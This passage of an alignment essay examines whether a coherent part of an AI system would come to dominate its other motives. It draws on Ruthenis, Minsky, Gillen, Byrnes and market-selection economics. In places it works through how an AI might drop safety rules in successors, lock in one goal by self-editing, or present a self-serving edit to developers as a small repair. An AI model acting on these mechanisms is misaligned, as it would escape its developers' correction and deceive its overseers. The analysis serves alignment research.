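2. Each heuristic initially learns only about its own subject. One may recognise cats and another mice. But a cat nearby makes a mouse less likely, so the system predicts better if they pool what they have learned. This produces a shared *world-model*.
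3. When heuristics recommend incompatible actions, the system has to choose. It develops a channel in which each heuristic signals how strongly it is activated. These signals have no common scale, so a heuristic whose strength ranges from 0 to 10 always loses to one that ranges from 30 to 500.
4. The world is too varied for fixed habits, so training adds a general *planner*. Given a target and the world-model, the planner works out which actions would reach the target.

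Ruthenis argues that training would not point the planner directly at whatever earns reward, because performance would drop. A planner pointed that way would bypass everything the heuristics have learned, most of which exists only as habits and not as facts in the world-model.

The planner therefore serves the heuristics. They can set the problem it works on, as when pain makes a person think only about how to stop the pain. They can interfere with its search, as when fear keeps a person from considering certain plans. They can also override its result, as when someone jumps back from a sudden threat.

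According to Ruthenis, the heuristics direct the planner at first but gradually become something it takes into account. The planner cannot read the heuristics directly, so it studies when they become active and imagines how they would respond in other situations. It then infers what each heuristic is for and adds this to the world-model. Because this improves its plans, training gives the planner more computing power and weakens the heuristics' control over it. Training also lets the planner set problems for its own later runs, which puts it in the position of a chair.

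Finally, the planner combines the goals it has inferred into as few as possible, partly because a system that pursues conflicting goals can be exploited. Ruthenis imagines a vain man who grew up loving expensive cars and silk pillows. The man concludes that he really values high status, and would now happily exchange the cars and pillows for yachts and champagne.

The result can depend on the order in which the planner considers the goals. For example, a person may like looking at spiders and reading about them, but panic when one is near. If she lives where spiders are rare, she may conclude that she likes them. When she later moves somewhere full of spiders, she may treat her fear as an exception, or suppress it. If she had felt all three reactions equally often from the start, she might have decided that spiders are quite interesting but unpleasant.

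The planner only partly fits the takeover argument, because it starts with no goal of its own. If it summarised the heuristics accurately, the result would be closer to a compromise among them than to a takeover. But Ruthenis expects it to make mistakes and take shortcuts, such as adopting a ready-made ideology, so its final goal might have little to do with the original heuristics.

Some heuristics may also be able to interfere with the planner's reasoning about goals, which would give them more influence on the outcome than heuristics that can't. For instance, a heuristic might block any line of thought that leads to hating one's friends, or stop the merging of goals altogether. Ruthenis suggests that this is how people come to hold firm moral rules, such as the doctor's.

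### Why the heuristics would lose control

One commenter on *Value Formation* questioned this reversal and could not see why the heuristics would lose control to the planner. The commenter argued that the planner probably arises because heuristics learn to control some shared machinery for solving problems. More general heuristics could then keep directing the planner, even when it studies the other heuristics. The commenter also wondered why a part that values people would ever support a plan in which people die.

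Ruthenis replied that in an advanced agent, the planner's interpretation of the parts has more power than the parts themselves. A planner devoted to earning reward would eventually do at least as well as any collection of heuristics, because it could create whatever heuristics it needed. Training would push the system toward giving this planner control, even though the parts would not want to hand it over.

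This shows that such a planner would perform well if training produced it. Ruthenis distinguishes this from the claim that training would select it. The reversal still depends on each small step toward an independent planner improving performance. Giving the planner more computing power seems likely to do so. It is less clear that reducing the heuristics' control over the planner would, since a better planner would also make the heuristics that use it more effective.

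Another commenter doubted that the planner is a single party, because it works on one problem at a time, for whichever goal invoked it. During each run, it has a reason to prevent later runs from merging that goal into something else. Most runs would share this interest, so they might jointly block the merging.

Ruthenis answered that most runs don't look that far ahead. Someone planning how to escape certain death, for example, doesn't worry about how moral philosophy might later change their wish to survive. Training might also make merging goals a fixed habit before any run could resist it. But Ruthenis accepted that real people do resist. Some refuse to give up a moral rule when they hear an abstract argument against it, so the merging could stop at any point.

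The planner is also limited by its slowness. One reply in the discussion, apparently by Ruthenis, points out that quick heuristics remain valuable in a fight, and that agents that removed them all and relied on slow reasoning would not live long. Other parts of the agent may also protect a heuristic that can't protect itself. For example, a concern for health might favour removing a taste for chips, but a stronger wish to enjoy life could prevent this.

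An AI system's heuristics may be less protected from its planner than a person's. Ruthenis notes that human habits keep learning, so they can learn when to interfere with a plan that threatens them. If a network's weights no longer change, its heuristics can't learn this, but the planner can still learn more about the heuristics each time it runs. This is probably the best reason to think the planner would win in an AI system even if it doesn't in a person.

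### Using parts without understanding them

A part may be able to use the others without understanding them as a planner would. Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research, argued in his 1986 book *The Society of Mind* that a mind consists of many simple agents that constantly exploit one another. In the book's section *Exploitation*, an agent called Thirst needs a cup of water but doesn't know what a cup looks like or how to reach for one. It makes another agent, See, imagine a cup, and switches on Find, which looks for whatever See has in mind. Find then switches on Get. If See's attention shifts to something else in the meantime, Get picks up the wrong object.

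None of these agents loses anything, and Minsky regards such exploitation as the source of a mind's power. He uses "exploit" to mean "make use of", while the takeover argument requires one part to gain at another's expense.

His best-known example comes closer to that. He was working on a technical theory and starting to fall asleep when he imagined that a rival, "Professor Challenger", was about to develop the same technique. This made him angry enough to stay awake. Challenger was in fact a friend who worked in a completely different field, but the two had recently argued. Minsky describes the episode as a contest between agents. Work could not switch off Sleep or switch on Anger directly, so it used a fantasy about Challenger to switch on Anger, which switched off Sleep. *Emotion*, another section of the book, describes Anger as simply a tool for Work, like a stick for reaching something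 too far away.

Minsky returned to the story in *Emotional Exploitation*, part of a draft for a later book, where an imaginary student asks why Work cannot simply switch off Sleep. Minsky answers that this would be too dangerous, because people would starve if Work could also switch off Hunger, so evolution favoured brains that keep such systems out of Work's direct reach. Indirect control is harder to get right. Minsky would have fallen asleep if he had felt too little anger, and forgotten his theory if he had felt too much. Another character, Celia, resists a chocolate cake by picturing a friend who looks gorgeous in a swimsuit, but she may eat the whole cake if envy depresses her.

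The story shows how a part could steer a system by changing what the system thinks about, without giving the other parts anything in return. But it is only Minsky's interpretation of a moment in his own mind. Work also has not taken over, because Sleep will return each evening and Work will have to trick it again.

Minsky's *noncompromise principle* gives coherence a more direct advantage. According to the summary in *Society of Mind* (2015), a set of MIT Media Lab course slides, an agent grows weaker among its competitors the longer its subordinates stay in conflict, and other agents take control if the conflict isn't settled soon. A presentation part that keeps hesitating between tables, charts and prose would thus lose its turn to an experiment part with settled preferences. The delay would be enough, even if nobody exploited the presentation part's preferences. But the principle explains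 only which part acts next. Unless something makes the loss permanent, the presentation part gets another chance when the next report is due.

Minsky's *From Pain to Suffering* also distinguishes a *suppressor*, which vetoes an action that someone is already considering, from a *censor*, which works earlier and keeps the idea from occurring to them. People may not know that a censor is at work. A part that acts as a censor has the power of a chair who leaves an option off the agenda. Other parts can hardly object, as they could to a veto, because they have never considered the plan.

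### Guilt, criticism and coercion

A part that loses a decision may become more prominent afterwards. The post *Towards Sub-agent Dynamics and Conflict* describes preferences as competing for a person's attention. In its example, Bob is a vegan who also wants to be a good member of his family, and his family serves him chicken at Christmas. He will feel guilty whichever preference loses. The guilt may lead him to donate to an animal charity if he eats the chicken, or to be especially kind to his relatives if he refuses.

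In a takeover, each victory should make the next one easier. Guilt works against this by directing attention to the preference that has just lost. An AI system would have this protection only if something in it kept track of neglected aims, and training might not produce such a mechanism.

A commenter on the post thought that far-sighted motives nevertheless tend to win. Suppose someone wakes up with a hangover after a party. Her wish to be productive gives her a reason to promise herself never to drink again, while her wish for fun is too short-sighted to give her a reason to protect it. Each motive controls her attention some of the time, but only the wish to be productive leads her to weaken the other. The commenter admitted that many people keep drinking for years. Friends and advertising keep reviving the wish for fun, and it can become far-sighted too, once going to parties is part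 of how someone sees herself.

Ngo thinks that one emotional part of the mind often uses reasoning to attack others. The more articulate parts criticise the rest, for example by insisting that a person is worthless unless her career succeeds. We would call it verbal abuse if someone said such things to another person. An articulate part gains control this way because it can put its case into words, even if its aims are no more consistent than those of the parts it criticises.

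Such coercion can work in the short term but often backfires, because the coerced parts become resentful and may resist even when they would otherwise have agreed. A person who forces herself to work may start to flinch from all work, and Ngo suggests this can end in burnout. He is describing people, and a network's heuristics may not feel resentment. But if they can learn, they could start to block whatever usually happens before they are overruled, which would have a similar effect.

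### The doorkeeper

In a passage that Minsky quotes, Sigmund Freud describes the mind as a large anteroom, crowded with impulses, that leads to a smaller room where consciousness resides. A doorkeeper between the two rooms turns away the impulses he disapproves of. To take over by controlling attention, a coherent part of an AI system would have to decide what gets attention, as the doorkeeper does, and those decisions would have to affect what the system does.

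Control of attention or of the order of choices matters only if the system's decisions pass through a single bottleneck, such as one queue. If ten processes run in parallel, each acting on its own subject, the part that sets the agenda for one of them controls little else. Ruthenis's planner needs both the shared channel and the shared world-model, and whether language models contain shared channels of this kind is a question for experiments.

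The part must also keep the job of chair and use it consistently. When the three voting parts take turns as chair, each gets its favourite plan a third of the time. A permanent chair with cyclic preferences might push for A one day and B the next, so its influence would mostly cancel out. A coherent part can push in the same direction every time, but so could a simple habit of always considering the fastest plan first, even without any wider aim. Either could be replaced if the other parts could appoint a new chair, unless it also controlled when that question came up. A part that could edit the others would have a more direct way to keep its position.

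Finally, the excluded parts must be unable to draw attention on their own. Hunger and pain, for example, can interrupt whatever a person is doing. Minsky thinks that people are born with alarms that can reset all their priorities in an emergency. A designer could likewise let a safety part interrupt any plan, even when no other part has consulted it.

But Work kept Minsky awake by using an imaginary rival to set off such an alarm. A coherent part could use false alarms to push other matters aside, at least until the system stopped responding to them. Real alarms would then be useless too. So a designer who lets some parts interrupt must also make it hard for other parts to trigger the interruption.

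## Changing the other motives through self-modification and successors

A part that can edit the rest of the system can weaken or delete the other parts, so it doesn't need to trade with them or control what they look at. It can also leave them alone and build a new AI system without them to do most of the work.

### A rule that ends with its owner

Jeremy Gillen, who criticised drafts of *Foom & Doom 2* and commented on the published post, restated the Internal Competition Argument in terms of successors. Suppose an AI wants more people to stay alive. If it builds a successor, it will give the successor the same aim, because that will save more lives. Suppose instead that an AI only refuses to commit murder itself. Building a machine isn't murder, so the refusal gives the AI no reason to build a machine that also refuses. Gillen concludes that such a rule, unlike a preference about the world,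 needs an extra mechanism to be passed on to successors.

Suppose an AI has both a wish to save lives and a rule against killing, and must choose between two designs for its successor. A successor with the rule would save 1,000 lives. A successor without it would save 1,010, because it would sometimes kill one person to save several. The wish to save lives favours the second design, and the rule doesn't favour either. The AI therefore builds the second successor, which is willing to kill, and doesn't break its own rule by doing so.

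Gillen considers self-modification a similar process, but the two can come apart, depending on what exactly the AI objects to.

| What the AI wants | Reason to keep the motive in its later self | Reason to give it to a separate successor |
|---|---|---|
| Not to commit murder now | No | No |
| Never to commit murder itself | Yes | No |
| That there be fewer murders | Yes | Yes |

The first row includes the doctor who will not lie today, even to prevent five lies tomorrow. Her rule wouldn't stop her from taking a pill that turned her into a liar.

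Gillen says only that the rule won't *necessarily* survive. Many successors may be edited copies of the original AI, and these would keep the rule unless an edit removed it. But the AI's other motives give it a reason to remove a rule that forbids something useful, and the rule itself gives it no reason to resist the removal.

Gillen compares such a rule to disgust at picking up insects. Someone who feels this disgust may happily let another person pick them up, and may want to lose the disgust if it interferes with other goals. He thinks people's refusal to murder seems sturdier only because they also want to prevent suffering and death. Another commenter objected that disgust, unlike a moral rule, is an impulse most people don't endorse. Gillen answered that some people endorse their disgust and would not remove it if they could.

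Gillen said that of Byrnes's three arguments, this one came closest to something he believed. But he expects advanced AI to keep motives that are not purely consequentialist, so he isn't predicting a complete takeover.

### Two utility functions that take turns

Another commenter on Byrnes's post considered an AI that uses one utility function, u₁, in some situations and a different one, u₂, in others. The commenter thought this would be unstable, because whenever the AI is using u₁, it has a reason to change its code so that it always uses u₁.

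Suppose an assistant has 60 coding tasks and 40 conversations ahead of it, in random order. It uses u₁ for coding and u₂ for conversation. Each function gets one point for every task the assistant uses it for and nothing for the others. The assistant can edit itself at any time, and an edit is permanent.

| | Points by u₁ | Points by u₂ |
|---|---|---|
| No edit | 60 | 40 |
| Edit so that u₁ always applies | 100 | 0 |
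| Edit so that u₂ always applies | 0 | 100 |

During a coding task, the assistant judges by u₁ and prefers 100 points to 60. During a conversation, it judges by u₂ and prefers 100 to 40. It has the same incentive under u₂, and gains more because u₂ is in force less often. Whichever function is in force during the first task wins.

There is a 60% chance that the first task is a coding task, so before it begins, the expected scores are 60 points for u₁ and 40 for u₂, the same as if edits were impossible. If the edit takes as long as five tasks, the expected scores drop to 57 and 38. A ban on edits would then raise both expected scores. But once the first task begins, breaking the ban gives the function in force a higher expected score, so the ban, like John and David's contract, needs something to enforce it.

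In another online discussion, a commenter imagined Alice, who becomes a werewolf at every full moon. The human Alice may want to chain up the werewolf, cure herself or brainwash her other self. Or the two may agree to become a single agent with compromise goals, so that they stop undoing each other's work. The commenter expected the strongest of several competing agents to try to seize control. But an agent can be strongest for reasons other than coherence. The human Alice, for example, may have the advantage because she has most of the month to buy chains, while the werewolf may think only about that night's hunt.

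In the example of the assistant, u₁ and u₂ are equally coherent, so coherence can't explain which one wins. If an edit takes only a moment, the first part to act wins, and an impulsive habit could act first as well as a careful planner. If an edit takes many tasks, the winner must protect its half-finished work while the other function is active, which favours a part that plans ahead. A part with cyclic preferences might also abandon each edit halfway for one it likes better. A simple habit of being polite would neither start an edit nor detect one started by another part.

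The incentive also depends on what each function values. If u₁ values only good code in coding tasks, changing how the AI behaves in conversations doesn't increase u₁ unless the conversations affect the code. The values DragonGod describes, each active mainly in its own context, might therefore coexist more easily than two functions that each assign value to everything.

Byrnes replied that we can always describe the two functions and the switch between them as one larger utility function. That description makes no difference if the assistant still judges edits by whichever function is in force. But if it judges them by the larger function, which counts u₁'s points for coding tasks and u₂'s points for conversations, the unedited assistant scores 60 + 40 = 100. Making u₁ permanent would reduce the score to 60, and making u₂ permanent would reduce it to 40, so the assistant would reject both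 edits.

### Continuing properties and responsibility

One of Byrnes's two answers to Gillen's argument about successors was that an AI may want the world to keep a certain property continuously, such as a particular person staying in power. This wish isn't about who acts, so it gives the AI a reason to build successors that share it. It also doesn't necessarily make the AI seek power in every way that a purely consequentialist AI would.

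Gillen agreed that such wishes survive self-modification well. But he thought that purely future-directed preferences can be a good approximation when value adds up over time, because most of the value then lies in the future. Suppose the AI could take power from the person for one year and thereby ensure that she keeps it for the following 99, whereas otherwise she would probably keep it for 80 years and then lose it. An AI that wants to maximize her years in power would take it from her, but one that refuses to interrupt her power would not. Both might say they wanted her to stay in power, so a developer would have to find out which wish an AI had.

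The commenter who raised the switching case wanted Byrnes to write down the utility function he had in mind. Otherwise, Byrnes might imagine different trade-offs in different cases. A precise function with all the properties he wanted might be so complex that training would be unlikely to produce it. Byrnes agreed that he had not written one down.

His other answer appealed to responsibility. Wanting to be a good friend is a wish about oneself, so by Gillen's argument it might not extend to a successor. But someone who builds a robot to murder you has been a bad friend, even though the robot does the killing. If an AI had this sense of responsibility, its rule would also cover what its successors do.

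Byrnes wasn't sure this would work. He wondered whether the idea of responsibility might contain loopholes, or stop making sense once an AI understood the philosophy better. He also suspected he might be turning "I want to be a good friend" into "I want you to continuously thrive", which is a wish about the world.

Gillen thought responsibility could provide a lot of stability, but that the versions with fewer loopholes looked more like goals about consequences. Describing his own integrity, he said he mostly asks whether a person ends up better off by their own standards and understands what he is doing and why. He also has some softer rules, such as not crossing privacy boundaries to learn things a person might not want him to know. These help him reject bad plans quickly and keep him from using a complicated argument to justify something hurtful.

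Even if Gillen is right, one motive has not necessarily taken control of the others. An AI whose rule against betraying friends has become a wish that they thrive still cares about its friends, and its wish to finish experiments has gained no control over that concern. The drawback is that the AI might now deceive a friend for her own good, which the original rule forbade.

### Passing on integrity

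The commenter who objected to the disgust example thought that the rules developers actually want would fare better. He imagined a developer asking an AI that deeply values honesty and integrity to build the AI's own successor. The developer asks it to give the successor integrity, to make sure the successor won't disempower people, and to say so if it isn't going to do the job properly. The commenter thought an AI with real integrity would either try to pass on its values or admit that it wouldn't.

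Gillen agreed, but he saw the instructions and the AI's willingness to follow them as the extra machinery his argument requires. He doubted that anyone knows how to build this machinery so that it keeps working as the AI becomes much more intelligent, corrects its own biases and discovers new options.

The commenter replied that developers could test for it. If an AI doesn't secretly pursue other goals, either it fails the tests and the developers try again, or it passes and they have probably succeeded, provided they were careful. He still saw a substantial chance of catastrophe. He also found it bizarre that someone might endorse a rule enough to keep it themselves but not enough to pass it on to a successor, since a person's future self is a kind of successor.

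The table above contains such a case, an AI that wants never to commit murder itself but doesn't mind what others do. The commenter may still be right that few people think about integrity this way. Gillen was surprised that the commenter expected an AI's values to remain stable as it learned and thought, since people's values often change. Gillen said he could explain why he expected instability, but didn't do so in that exchange. They didn't settle whether an AI's values would remain stable. Tests of present behaviour can't settle this alone, because an AI might pass them and still revise its values later.

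### Refusing to become a maximiser

A system that judges edits by all its current values may refuse the edit that would make it most coherent. DragonGod, who had said that such an agent would refuse a pill to make it strongly coherent, discussed the same idea in an earlier post, *Contra "Strong Coherence"* (2023). A commenter on that post, apparently cfoster0, predicts that an agent will become more coherent as its values stop conflicting. It would fix inconsistencies in matters it currently cares about a great deal. But it wouldn't want to start maximising a single utility function in everything, because that change would go against its existing preferences.

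Suppose an assistant has three equally influential values: careful code, kindness in conversations, and new ideas in research. A proposal to maximise careful code everywhere does nothing for the other two values, so both will weigh against it. Even the first may not weigh in favour of it if that value doesn't extend to conversations or research. All three could weigh in favour of a proposal to stop wasting processor time, which would also make the assistant more coherent.

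The same post quotes the user TurnTrout, who regards utility as a measuring stick that an agent can use when it is helpful. Someone who cares about both dogs and diamonds might use it to avoid a plan that gives her fewer of each, without committing to one fixed exchange rate between them in every situation. On this view, a part that calculates utilities could become very useful without replacing the parts it serves, though Ruthenis's planner also starts out serving other parts.

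Another commenter pointed out that an agent that won't turn itself into a maximiser might still build a separate one. A different commenter thought people are doing something like this, remaining somewhat incoherent because building more coherent machines is quicker than changing themselves.

DragonGod answered that nobody knows how to design a sophisticated intelligence directly, so we can only produce one by search, for example by training a network. DragonGod doubted that search would produce utility maximisers. The commenter replied that a builder can always put a mind inside a loop where the mind suggests plans, the loop scores them by a fixed goal, and the system carries out the best one. The commenter called this inefficient and a very bad idea for most goals, but thought that determined builders could make it more efficient. If so, an agent's refusal to change itself would not prevent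 a maximiser from existing.

An incoherent AI could still have a good reason not to build a maximiser. In the discussion about Alice, another participant thought that we surely wouldn't turn ourselves into superintelligent maximisers without any guarantee that our values would survive, and that an incoherent AI intelligent enough to see the problem would refuse for the same reason. The reply was that we should ask what the AI would do if it had good guarantees and plenty of time. Suppose an AI expects to achieve 60% of what it wants if it builds nothing. A maximiser would achieve everything if it had the right goal and nothing if it had the wrong one. The AI should build the maximiser only if it is more than 60% confident of getting the goal right.

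A system that builds a maximiser must also choose the maximiser's goal. If all the system's values influence that choice, the goal will be a compromise. A coherent part takes over in this way only if it can write its own goal into the maximiser.

### How far reform goes

Some commenters expected self-modification to be hard to avoid. One of them thought the best AI we can design might be incoherent. We would then have to either build it and hope it stays well aligned as it makes itself more coherent, or build an AI that is coherent from the start but less well aligned. The commenter considered the first option risky and the second worse.

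Grace conjectures that reform leaves an agent close to where it started but less conflicted, which makes that hope more reasonable. She calls this hypothesis initially plausible for many ways of reforming. The result in a particular case depends on what the agent's preferences are made of and how it detects and resolves problems. She also doubts that incoherent preferences have any well-defined right way to be corrected.

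But in Grace's example of the creature that settles on trading twelve blue balls for a red one, a rate of ten or fifteen would also have been close to where it started. Suppose the creature will trade for 100 red balls whatever rate it settles on. It would give up 1,000 blue balls at a rate of ten and 1,500 at a rate of fifteen, so a part that wanted to keep blue balls could save 500 by choosing ten instead of fifteen. Her conjecture doesn't determine which part chooses the rate.

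Several small reforms could also add up to a large change. If each one moved the price by one blue ball in the same direction, ten reforms could take it from twelve to two. Grace's conjecture doesn't predict such a drift, because the creature is no longer conflicted once it settles on twelve. A coherent part would have to create or invent new conflicts to get more reforms.

Grace also expects reform to reduce waste. She compares an incoherent agent to a company that rotates among three chief executives. One may spend a week expanding into textiles before the next cuts everything outside the main business. Developers who expected an AI to become more effective this way might overlook a real takeover.

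### Who proposes and who approves

In the switching case, whichever function is in force both proposes and approves edits, so the first one to act takes full control. If it could only propose edits, the result would depend on who else had to approve them.

If every part must approve an edit, neither u₁ nor u₂ can become permanent without the other's consent, and any edit that passes will probably be a compromise. But this doesn't solve Gillen's problem, because a veto over edits protects only a part that cares what the edited system will do. A part that only refuses to commit murder itself has no objection to a successor without that rule, so it will approve the design that saves 1,010 lives. Likewise, a part with a gap in its preferences may let another part fill it.

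Majority approval is weaker still. Suppose ten parts have equal weight, and a majority may delete a part and divide its weight equally among the rest. If the parts don't look ahead, nine will vote to delete the tenth, eight will vote to delete the ninth, and so on until only two remain. The part that proposes the deletions can ensure it is one of the two, raising its weight from 10% to 50% with majority approval at every step. It can't delete the last rival by vote, because neither has a majority. Parts that looked ahead might reject the first deletion, knowing they could be next.

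The system could also judge each edit by all its current values together, as the assistant did with the larger utility function. It would then reject both attempts to make one function permanent, and Grace's modest reforms would be the most likely to pass. But the system still has to predict what each edit would do. If the planning part both writes the proposals and predicts their effects for the other parts, it can describe an edit that serves only itself as a small repair.

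A developer could approve edits from outside the AI. Grace describes an owner who refuses to pay $13 for a red ball, and an AI that buys her one for $15 on a Tuesday, when it values red balls more. The AI may be perfectly consistent, but the owner has a reason to change it, and the change will serve her valuation, not one held by any part of the AI. If she relies on the AI to tell her what an edit will do, she has the same difficulty as the other parts. The developer who asked an AI to admit if it wasn't going to do the job properly could rely on the answer only if the AI already had the integrity he wanted it to pass on.

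## Whether small gains add up to lasting control

A part that earns credits by trading has to succeed many times and keep what it earns, while a part that can delete its rivals may need to succeed only once. Economists have long asked a similar question about markets. Milton Friedman argued in 1953 that a business that fails to act as if it maximised returns will lose resources and can survive only if someone adds more from outside. Others similarly argued that investors who forecast badly lose their money to those who forecast well. Blume and Easley (2008), in *Market Selection and Asset Pricing*, call this idea the market selection hypothesis and note that people believed it long before anyone examined it formally.

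### A repeated bet

Suppose two parts of an AI system have 100 credits each. In every round, they bet all their credits on whether a job will finish on time. Each job has a 60% chance of doing so. The accurate part knows this, so it bets 60% of its credits that the job will finish on time and 40% that it won't. The other part thinks both outcomes are equally likely and bets half its credits on each. The two parts then split the whole pot in proportion to how much each bet on the actual outcome.

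In the first round, the pot holds 110 credits on the job finishing on time and 90 on it finishing late. If it finishes on time, each winning credit pays 200/110, or about 1.82, so the accurate part ends up with about 109 credits and the other with about 91. If it finishes late, each winning credit pays about 2.22, so the accurate part ends up with about 89 and the other with about 111. The ratio of the accurate part's wealth to the other's is multiplied by 1.2 if the job is on time and by 0.8 if it is late. The same is true in every later round, however much each part owns, because both face the same odds.

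The logarithm of the ratio grows on average by

0.6 × ln 1.2 + 0.4 × ln 0.8 ≈ 0.0201

per round. Over many rounds, the ratio typically grows by a factor of e^0.0201 each time, or about 2%, so it takes about 114 rounds to reach ten to one.

| Rounds | Typical share of the accurate part | Chance that it has less than half |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 60% | 40% |
| 114 | 91% | 13% |
| 228 | 99% | 6% |

Smaller errors take much longer to matter. If the other part thought the probability was 0.59, the accurate part would need about 11,000 rounds to become ten times as rich.

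Coherence does not cause this takeover, although it looks like the gradual one the argument predicts. Both parts have consistent beliefs, but one of them is wrong. An inconsistent part could even beat a consistent one. For example, a part might give a probability of 55% when asked whether the job will "finish on time", and 65% when asked whether it will "avoid a delay". These answers contradict each other, but both are closer to the truth than 50%. If the two wordings are equally common, this part gains about 1.5% a round on the part that always says 50%, and becomes ten times as rich as the other after about 155 rounds.

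Blume and Easley point out that the odds in a market like this one become more accurate over time. The odds imply a probability equal to the average of the parts' beliefs, weighted by their wealth. This probability starts at 55% and moves toward 60% as the accurate part grows richer. Wealth shares change exactly as a careful reasoner's confidence in two rival hypotheses would. If no part is right, the one closest to the truth ends up with nearly all the wealth, and the odds come to reflect its error.

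If two parts are equally wrong, neither stays ahead permanently. Suppose the true probability is 0.5, one part always says 0.6 and the other always says 0.4. Each round multiplies or divides the ratio of their wealth by 1.5, with equal probability. When one outcome has come up six more times than the other, one part is about eleven times as rich, but its lead will eventually disappear. Someone who examined the system at that point could easily mistake a lead that came from luck for a takeover.

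### When accurate traders win

The parts in the bet never spend anything, but real traders do, and how much they save affects who ends up rich. Sandroni (2000), in *Do Markets Favor Agents able to Make Accurate Predictions?*, modeled traders who chose how much to save. Among traders who discounted the future at the same rate, those who predicted accurately prospered and drove out the rest.

*If You're so Smart, why Aren't You Rich?* (Blume and Easley, 2006) generalised this result to any allocation in which nobody could gain without someone else losing. Whether a trader survives under such an allocation depends only on its beliefs and on how much it discounts the future. Complete markets, in which people can bet on every possible outcome, produce these allocations.

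Their 2008 survey combines the two factors in a *survival index*:

ln β − I

Here β is the weight a trader gives to the next round compared with the present one, and I measures how far its beliefs are from the truth. For the part that always assigns 50%, I is 0.0201, which is the rate at which its share falls relative to the accurate part's. A trader whose index is lower than another trader's eventually loses its whole share.

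A mistaken trader can therefore make up for its errors by saving more. Suppose the accurate part saves 95% of its credits each round and the mistaken part saves 98%. Relative to the accurate part, the mistaken part gains about 3.1% a round from saving more and loses about 2% from betting badly, so it will typically be ten times as rich after about 210 rounds.

This is a problem for the takeover argument because most parts want credits in order to use them. The experiment part has to spend computing time to finish experiments. A part that hoards its computing time will build up more than the experiment part, but will achieve nothing until it starts spending. Parts that can wait are therefore better at accumulating credits, and a simple habit that is rarely active might wait better than a coherent part with urgent work.

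The theorems also assume that traders live forever, that total wealth stays within fixed limits, and that each trader maximises expected utility, added up over time. Because of this last assumption, they compare coherent traders only with other coherent traders. A 2008 study by Condie, which Blume and Easley summarise, comes closer to testing incoherence. It includes traders who consider a range of probabilities and prepare for the worst one, so no single probability explains all their choices. A part of an AI system that chose this way might put the chance of the job finishing on time between 50% and 70%. It would then refuse to take either side of a bet at odds that imply 60%.

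Such traders can survive alongside accurate expected-utility traders if the total wealth is the same whatever happens. They keep their wealth by not betting, but they have no effect on prices. If the total varies, someone must bear the risk, and the other traders earn a return for doing so. The cautious traders then vanish if the true probability lies well inside their range. Whether traders with this kind of incoherence survive therefore depends on whether they can stay out of the market at no cost.

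Being coherent and accurate doesn't guarantee survival either. Suppose a third part with only a few credits joins the first round of the bet. It knows the true probability and wants the highest expected number of credits. A credit bet on the job finishing on time returns 1.09 credits on average, and a credit bet against it returns 0.89, so this part bets everything on the job finishing on time. It has a 40% chance of losing everything in that round and, if it keeps betting this way, only a 0.6% chance of surviving ten rounds. A part that always bet 60% one way and 40% the other would outlast it, even though following that rule requires no preferences.

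The 2006 theorem excludes this part by assuming that traders will do almost anything to avoid having nothing. In earlier work, Blume and Easley gave traders fixed rules for saving and betting, and found that rational traders could lose to traders whose rules did not follow from any rational preferences. When everyone saves at the same rate, the winning rule is to maximise the expected logarithm of wealth. A coherent part would adopt this rule if it wanted to accumulate credits over a very long time, but many consistent goals would be better served by a different rule.

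Even among accurate learners, generality can be a handicap. Blume and Easley show that when traders all eventually learn the true probabilities, those who have to estimate more unknown quantities learn more slowly, and the market drives them out. The advantage of a part that estimates one quantity over a part that estimates three grows roughly in proportion to the number of rounds, so it is about ten times larger after 1,000 rounds than after 100. A narrow habit could therefore outgrow a general planner, as long as the habit's assumptions remain correct.

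### How mistaken traders survive

Accurate beliefs also can't win bets that nobody offers. Blume and Easley describe two people who buy an asset from a third. One correctly believes that money invested in the asset will double. The other thinks it will triple, so he saves more. The accurate buyer's share of the pair's wealth falls from a half to 40% after one period, and to less than 2% after ten. He would bet that the asset won't triple, but no such bet is available. In a more complicated version of the example, adding the missing bet makes the optimist's share shrink toward zero instead.

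The parts of an AI system may be in the same position, able to put computing time into projects but not to bet on one another's. An overconfident part that keeps reinvesting in its own project could then outgrow a more realistic one. In another model in the survey, with only money and one risky asset, some trader usually loses out in the end, but the traders' beliefs don't determine which one. Limits on borrowing can have a similar effect. *Wealth Dynamics and Asset Prices with Recursive Preferences and Heterogeneous Beliefs* (Rieger, 2018) simulates an economy in which people can borrow only against collateral, and finds that traders with non-rational expectations survive.

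Growth can also let mistaken traders survive, even when every bet is available. Blume and Easley discuss several studies of growing economies in which this happens, including one by Kogan, Ross, Wang and Westerfield from 2006. In a growing economy, traders gain by postponing spending until there is more to go round, and some are more willing to do this than others. Suppose the accurate part's utility is the logarithm of the credits it spends each round, while the mistaken part's is the square root, which levels off more slowly and so makes it more willing to wait. If both discount the future equally and the total number of credits grows by more than about 4% a round, the mistaken part ends up with nearly all of them. These preferences would matter even in an economy without uncertainty, so the effect has little to do with risk.

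In the standard model, one number describes both how much a trader dislikes risk and how much it dislikes uneven spending over time. QuantEcon's lecture *Survival and Long-Run Dynamics under Recursive Preferences* covers later work that lets the two differ. *Survival and Long-Run Dynamics with Heterogeneous Beliefs under Recursive Preferences* (Borovička, 2020) shows that traders with less accurate beliefs can then dominate the market or share it with more accurate ones. This happens for a broad range of plausible values when the dislike of risk is the stronger of the two.

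A more contested argument concerns *noise traders*, who act on worthless information. *The Survival of Noise Traders in Financial Markets* (De Long, Shleifer and colleagues, 1991) models noise traders who misjudge how risky their investments are. They take too much risk, earn higher returns on average, and are almost certain to end up with a large share of the wealth. De Long and colleagues assume that noise traders don't affect prices. Blume and Easley object that if such traders came to dominate, prices would reflect their mistakes, and better-informed traders might profit from those mistakes.

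They also reject the idea that noise traders could flourish as a group even if each one is likely to fail. Imagine a thousand reckless parts with one credit each. In every round, each part bets everything on a different job, which has a 60% chance of finishing on time. If it does, the part gets back 1.82 credits for each credit it bet. Otherwise, it loses everything. After ten rounds, about six parts will be left with nearly 400 credits each, so the group will have more than doubled its wealth. After twenty rounds, there is a 96% chance that no part has anything left. An infinite group would always have survivors, but an AI system has a finite number of parts.

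An earlier model by the same economists may be more relevant to AI. In *Noise Trader Risk in Financial Markets* (De Long, Shleifer and colleagues, 1989), noise traders make prices so unpredictable that rational traders don't dare to bet heavily against them. Blume and Easley say that this model cannot show whether noise traders survive, because it takes their number as given. But the strength of an erratic part in a trained network may also be fixed. If every restart restores that part at full strength, the other parts can gain at its expense indefinitely without driving it out.

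### An internal market in beliefs

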